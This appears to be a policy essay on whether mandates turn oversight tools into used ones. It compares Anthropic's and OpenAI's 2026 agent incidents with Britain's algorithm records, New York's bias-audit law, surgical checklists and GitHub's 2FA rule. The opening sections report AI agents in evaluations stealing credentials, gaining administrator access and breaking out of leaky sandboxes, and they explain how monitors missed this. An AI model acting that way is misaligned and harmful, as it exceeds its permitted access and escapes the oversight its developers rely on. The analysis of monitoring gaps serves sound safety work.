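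Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses were similar. Their rules for stopping a run differ more. Anthropic's classifier stops a run before anyone has looked at the alert, which saves time but will sometimes end a legitimate run. OpenAI leaves the decision to people for now, but it is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

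OpenAI's 30-minute rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, they let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that a severe alert was false to keep the run going.

The events of 19 July show roughly how much time the rule could save. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents stole more credentials and gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. A pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the first of those thefts. But staff did not know at first that the alert came from an evaluation, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations by type, and its new plan will specify which teams must respond,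 who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The 20% figure for computing power applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing that is. If monitored work made up 30% of the computing OpenAI uses to run its models, the monitors would add 6% to the total (0.30 × 0.20). That would be a substantial expense at OpenAI's scale, and it could be one reason the company did not monitor everything before. However, the company chose what to monitor by ranking risks, and it has since accepted both the expense and costly delays to its research.

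Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to follow similar practices when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It asks them to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model what it may and may not access, and run a live monitor that has been given those limits. The company is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

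There is limited evidence that the new measures work. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour from its own incidents, but it built them after those incidents, so the test doesn't show how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company judged much less severe. At least one of them, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, predates the new monitors. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then went beyond monitoring and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

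### Containment, scope, ownership and speed

The agents' speed explains some of the damage but little of why the developers failed to notice it. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed in its records for months. The agents' speed mattered once an alert had come, as on 19 July. The pace of development also mattered, because Anthropic built training environments faster than it could check them.

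Unclear ownership fits OpenAI's case well. Different people saw parts of the problem in May, June and July, but none of them both understood it and stopped the tests. It partly fits Anthropic's case, since either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the internet connection or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

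A shortage of staff or money is a weaker explanation. From April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most of the teams had met their goals by early summer. Yet Anthropic writes that its monitoring work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. More engineers would not have closed that gap unless someone had assigned them to it. Scarce attention better explains the backlog of flagged training environments. Neither company's account suggests that employees kept quiet for fear of blame, although a company might not publish such a finding.

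Most of what the monitors missed was outside their scope, and both companies seem to have left those gaps because they trusted their sandboxes. Anthropic wrote in July that running without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. One sandbox failed because of a misconfiguration and the other because of previously unknown software flaws, but both companies made the same mistake of treating isolation as a substitute for monitoring.

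That mistake was hard to correct through experience, because an unmonitored sandbox produces no alerts whether it is open to the internet or properly sealed. Anthropic's evaluations had been reaching the internet since at least January, but for six months the company saw nothing to suggest that they could.

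## Do mandates turn available tools into used ones?

A mandate, whether from a law, an organization's leadership or a platform, is the most direct remedy for non-use. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made live monitoring compulsory for work that had gone without it. Denmark's compulsory digital services brought in nearly everyone, including people who need help to use them. Mandates to check or document AI have had more mixed results. In Britain, the number of published records on government algorithms grew about twentyfold after the government required them. In New York City, researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking a rule on hiring software.

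### Britain's records of government algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that British public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool they use. A short part explains what the tool does and why, and a longer part covers its data, technical design, risks and procurement. The government publishes the completed records on a central website. It launched the standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and began making it compulsory for central government in March 2024.

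The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports a total of 59 ATRS records in May 2025, 53 of them new since the mandate. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a total of 125 by April 2026.

| Period | New records | Approximate pace |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to March 2024 (voluntary) | 6 | One every five months |
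| March 2024 to May 2025 | 53 | Four a month |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | 66 | Six a month |

Elena Hess-Rheingans was responsible for helping departments adopt the standard. She explains in Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that the mandate brought backing from ministers, but that agreement in a meeting doesn't make teams send in their records. Her team, which runs the standard, therefore approached departments in phases and worked with their chief data officers to find the tools that needed a record.

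The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (December 2024) set the rules on scope. It names the 17 bodies in the first phase and lists many tools that do or do not need a record. For example, a chatbot that answers the public needs one, but a similar chatbot for the staff IT desk does not. The exemptions come from freedom of information law, which officials already knew how to apply. Officials are generally expected to make a sensitive entry vaguer instead of withholding the whole record. In May 2025 the ATRS team simplified the template after hearing from the people who had to fill it in, and from July it offered public bodies tailored support sessions.

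Because this help came with the mandate, the totals don't separate their effects. Help alone had achieved little, since the government had piloted and revised the template during the voluntary years and still had only about six records. But the mandate doesn't explain all the later records either. In the months before May 2025, the team published 26 records from central government and its associated bodies, and 10 from local government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which the mandate did not cover.

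A count of records also doesn't show how many tools still lack one. Government departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March of that year. This is an achievement, but departments drew up the lists themselves, so they could meet the target even if they had overlooked some tools. The target also left out newer tools and the many public bodies outside the departments.

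It is still unclear whether the records serve their purpose. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in those algorithms. Its roadmap says the work provided insights for future policy but gives no findings. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, an earlier study by BritainThinks for the government, concluded that such records might increase understanding and trust only slightly, because most people have little interest in the subject. Participants expected journalists and researchers to read the records on their behalf.

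Compiling the records may be more useful than the records themselves. A department that has listed its tools can at least ask which of them it monitors. Few companies disclose having such a list.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

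In *Null Compliance*, Wright et al. (2024) checked how many employers had done this. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified what the students found and gave employers a chance to correct it.

| Employers | Number checked | Published a bias audit | Posted a notice |
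|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may have behaved differently. The law was also only a few months old, and compliance may have changed since. The students couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

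The evidence doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose to keep private. It might have sent its notices by email, or put the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these would be violations. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law.

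The 18 published audits don't show what share of employers complied with the audit rule, because it is unknown how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such tools, but 9% if 200 did.

### How employers can define themselves out of the law

Null compliance arises because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a hiring tool only if its score or ranking is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides other factors such as a person's judgement. The law does not apply to an employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted criteria. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, and an outsider could not tell which one the law covered without knowing how their recruiters make decisions.

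Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. That may be sensible, but it means the mandate can reduce the use of AI without increasing the use of audits. The British rules leave less room to argue that a tool is not covered, because they apply to any tool that meaningfully assists a decision affecting the public.

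An employer with a bad audit result also has a financial reason not to publish it. Local Law 144 sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws. If publishing a poor result raised the chance of a $2 million case by five percentage points, it would cost the employer $100,000 on average. If the city counts one violation a day, the largest fine for a year of not publishing is $547,500 (365 × $1,500). With a 1% chance of that fine, not publishing would cost $5,475 on average. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of the fine exceeded about 18%.

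The published results are consistent with employers reasoning this way. The audits contained 386 ratios comparing groups' success rates, and only nine were below the usual warning level of 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. Good tools could also produce good ratios, and the researchers can't prove that employers held back the bad ones.

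### An enforcement system that waited for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint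 to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

Lost calls probably don't explain why there were so few complaints, though. If only a quarter of real complaints got through, two complaints received would suggest about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of New York's size. A bigger problem is that job applicants have little to complain about unless they know that software screened them, and an employer that illegally posts no notice keeps them from knowing. Complaints work better for problems that victims can see, such as unpaid wages.

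The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data or the way companies had posted the results. A single company could account for several of these. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither review could have found an employer that had published nothing.

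The city department responsible for making employers use an oversight tool had two tools for better enforcement available, a formal workbook for investigating cases and an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when it judged the 32 companies. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department knew its own technical skills were limited.

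The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, staff training and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why people complain so rarely, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals concern the employers that are hardest to reach because they have published nothing and nobody complains about them.

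### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive in other areas. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the department's actions up to early April. They concerned hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, and none enforced Local Law 144.

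Those actions show that the department can make a rule costly to break. It won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against one employment agency. For the delivery workers' pay rules, it also described monthly reporting and a monitoring system that would let it spot violations quickly, without relying on workers to notice and complain. Nothing similar exists for hiring tools, since employers post their own audits and the city doesn't collect them centrally.

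The department may pay more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out a strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early interests. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Law firms have a commercial interest in warning clients about enforcement, but such warnings can lead companies to act, just as the prospect of regulation has helped practitioners win budgets for responsible AI. The effect would probably fade if no cases followed.

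Connecticut has drawn on the New York law but dropped its central requirement, that employers commission an audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people about automated tools that materially influence employment decisions. Courts may also consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test even if no regulator inspects them, because a careful test might help their defence, whereas in New York an honest audit can mainly help the claimant.

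### Australia's transparency statements

Since February 2025, Australia has required many national government bodies to publish a statement on how they use AI. A year later, a research team led by the University of Sydney found that the statements were often hard to locate and varied greatly in quality, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Very few agencies provided the clear, direct link the government recommended, and some statements did not meet the official standard.

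The researchers also identified 30 bodies that seemed to fall under the policy but for which they could find no statement. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, considered all 30 to be outside the policy's scope. This is close to null compliance, except that an official body had taken a position on whether the policy applied. The researchers recommend explicitly listing the organizations that must comply and publishing all the statements in one place. Britain publishes its records in one place and names many of the bodies covered, so a missing record is easier to notice there.

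To track their own use of AI, governments often rely on what each agency chooses to report. City & State (2026) describes another state audit, of New York City's use of AI, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use.

The Australian researchers also want a standard that rules out agency statements that meet the formal requirements but contain nothing useful to readers. Sociologists have studied this kind of compliance since the 1970s.

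### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt the same departments, procedures and policies as others in their field because these are seen as the mark of a proper organization, whether or not they help with the work. A school or hospital that lacks them may lose funding or public confidence. But these structures can get in the way of daily tasks or conflict with one another. Organizations then keep the official structure for outsiders to see while staff work much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because managers avoid close inspection and everyone assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith.

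A company may sincerely adopt a policy that people will review every alert, and the staff may sincerely intend to follow it. If nobody checks that they do, the policy can stay in place for years after the reviews have stopped.

Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) applied similar ideas to American civil rights law, using a survey of 346 organizations. The law banned discrimination in employment but left it unclear what an employer had to do. Employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination rules and special offices, and over time these came to define compliance. Edelman argued that this is most likely when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced.

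Local Law 144 has all three features. Its scope depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, it requires an audit but no particular result, and the city hardly enforced it for two years. But most employers in the New York study showed no sign of even symbolic compliance, because the law let them conclude that they didn't have to comply. The Australian statements fit Edelman's account better, since the agencies published documents that often revealed little.

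Symbolic structures sometimes come to have real effects. Edelman noted that an office created for show may employ people who believe in its purpose and press for change from within. The same could happen with a newly hired AI compliance officer, or with a British civil servant who has to list a department's algorithms and starts asking how well they work. Wright and colleagues hope Local Law 144 will have this effect by making employers pause and discuss what their hiring tools do.

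### Surgical checklists before and after a mandate

Decoupling is hard to test with AI audits because few researchers can observe what organizations do after they publish one. Surgical safety checklists offer a better test because they cost almost nothing, many hospitals have adopted them, and researchers can count patient deaths.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given antibiotics. Eight hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced the checklist, and local teams trained staff and collected data. The death rate fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients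 before the change to 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and the hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations.

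| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Relative change | 47% lower | About 9% lower, not statistically significant |
| Complications before | 11% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7% | 3.82% |

The Ontario study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The study was large enough to rule out anything like the near-halving in the earlier study, but not a modest benefit.

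In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the disappointing result probably came from staff not really using the checklists. Ticking the boxes does not protect patients if the team skips the conversation the checklist is supposed to start. Hospitals that had to publish their compliance also had a reason to tick every box. If he is right, Ontario is a clear case of decoupling.

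There are other explanations. Ontario's patients were already less than half as likely to die, so there may have been fewer errors for a checklist to catch. Three months may have been too short for surgical teams to change their habits. The original study may also have overstated the benefit, because it compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, and recorded roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after. Hospitals that volunteered for the study and received training may have improved in other ways at the same time.

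A Dutch study offers some support for Leape. In *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) studied about 25,500 patients at one hospital. When staff completed the whole checklist, the odds of death were 56% lower than before the hospital introduced it, but they were no lower when staff completed only part of it or none. However, staff are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, though such adjustments rarely capture every difference.

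The eight-hospital study had recorded what staff did, which Ontario's compliance figures could not show. Teams there completed all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. Even with training and observers, more than four in ten patients missed at least one step, so Ontario's near-perfect figures are hard to take literally. A company's report that its staff reviewed 100% of a monitor's alerts deserves the same suspicion.

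### GitHub's login requirement

A mandate can also work without relying on anyone's report. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing software code, has long offered two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. This makes it much harder for someone with a stolen password to tamper with software that millions of people may use. Although it was free and took a few minutes to set up, only about 16.5% of active users had turned it on by May 2022, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* (2022).

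GitHub then announced that everyone who contributes code would have to use two-factor authentication, and began enforcing the rule in March 2023. It applied the rule to one group of users at a time, choosing each group based on its records of what people did on the site, such as publishing software. Each person got 45 days' notice with reminders. Users could delay for one week after the deadline, and then lost normal access to their accounts until they complied.

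GitHub reported in *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) that nearly 95% of the code contributors it required in 2023 to use two-factor authentication adopted it. The number using it rose by 54% among all active contributors, including those not yet subject to the requirement. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many break-ins the change prevented. Some of those who didn't adopt it may have abandoned their accounts. But GitHub measured use directly instead of relying on self-reports.

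Supporting users mattered here too. GitHub tested the process on small groups before extending it, asked users to check their new login method 28 days after setting it up, and encouraged them to register a second method in case they lost their phone. Support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, even though more people were using it. Without these measures, the rule might have locked out many legitimate developers and created pressure to abandon it.

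Users could still meet the requirement with codes sent by text message, which a determined attacker can intercept. But even this weakest option adds some protection at each login, whereas a bias audit that nobody reads adds none.

### Who notices, and what happens next

The mandates differ most in who can tell that someone has not complied, and in what follows when they do.

| Mandate | Who can tell | What follows | What rose |
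|---|---|---|---|
| British algorithm records | A central team, for tools that departments have listed | Reminders and help | Published records |
| Local Law 144 | Often nobody outside the employer | Fines in principle, but little enforcement | A small number of audits and notices |
| Australian AI statements | An oversight agency, if it considers the body in scope | No clear penalty | Statements of uneven quality |
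| Ontario's checklist reporting | The hospital's own staff | A worse published figure | Reported use, with no clear fall in deaths |
| GitHub's login rule | GitHub, at every login | Loss of access | Use of the tool |

Penalties alone don't explain the difference in compliance. New York can impose heavy fines but got little visible compliance, while Britain increased its records about twentyfold, mostly by following up with departments and helping them. The British team could follow up because it knew which departments owed it records, whereas New York would first have had to find out which employers used a covered tool.

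A mandate's effect also depends on what it requires people to do. GitHub required people to log in with a second factor, which itself keeps thieves out. The other mandates required evidence of a protective act, such as a document or a reported percentage, which people can produce without making anyone safer. Laws on reporting AI incidents have a similar weakness, because a developer can comply without looking for incidents.

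A company could apply GitHub's method to its own AI agents. Its computing platform could withhold credentials from each agent until the agent's activity log reaches the monitor. Engineers would then not have to remember to turn on monitoring, and the monitor would cover every agent on the platform. Agents running elsewhere, such as in an outside contractor's test environment, would still go unmonitored, as they did at Anthropic.

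Reading alerts is harder to enforce this way, because a computer can check whether someone opened an alert but not whether they thought about it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly addresses this, because neglecting a serious alert now stops the work. But a hurried engineer could still dismiss the alert as a false alarm to get the agent running again, much as a surgical team can tick a box without doing the check.
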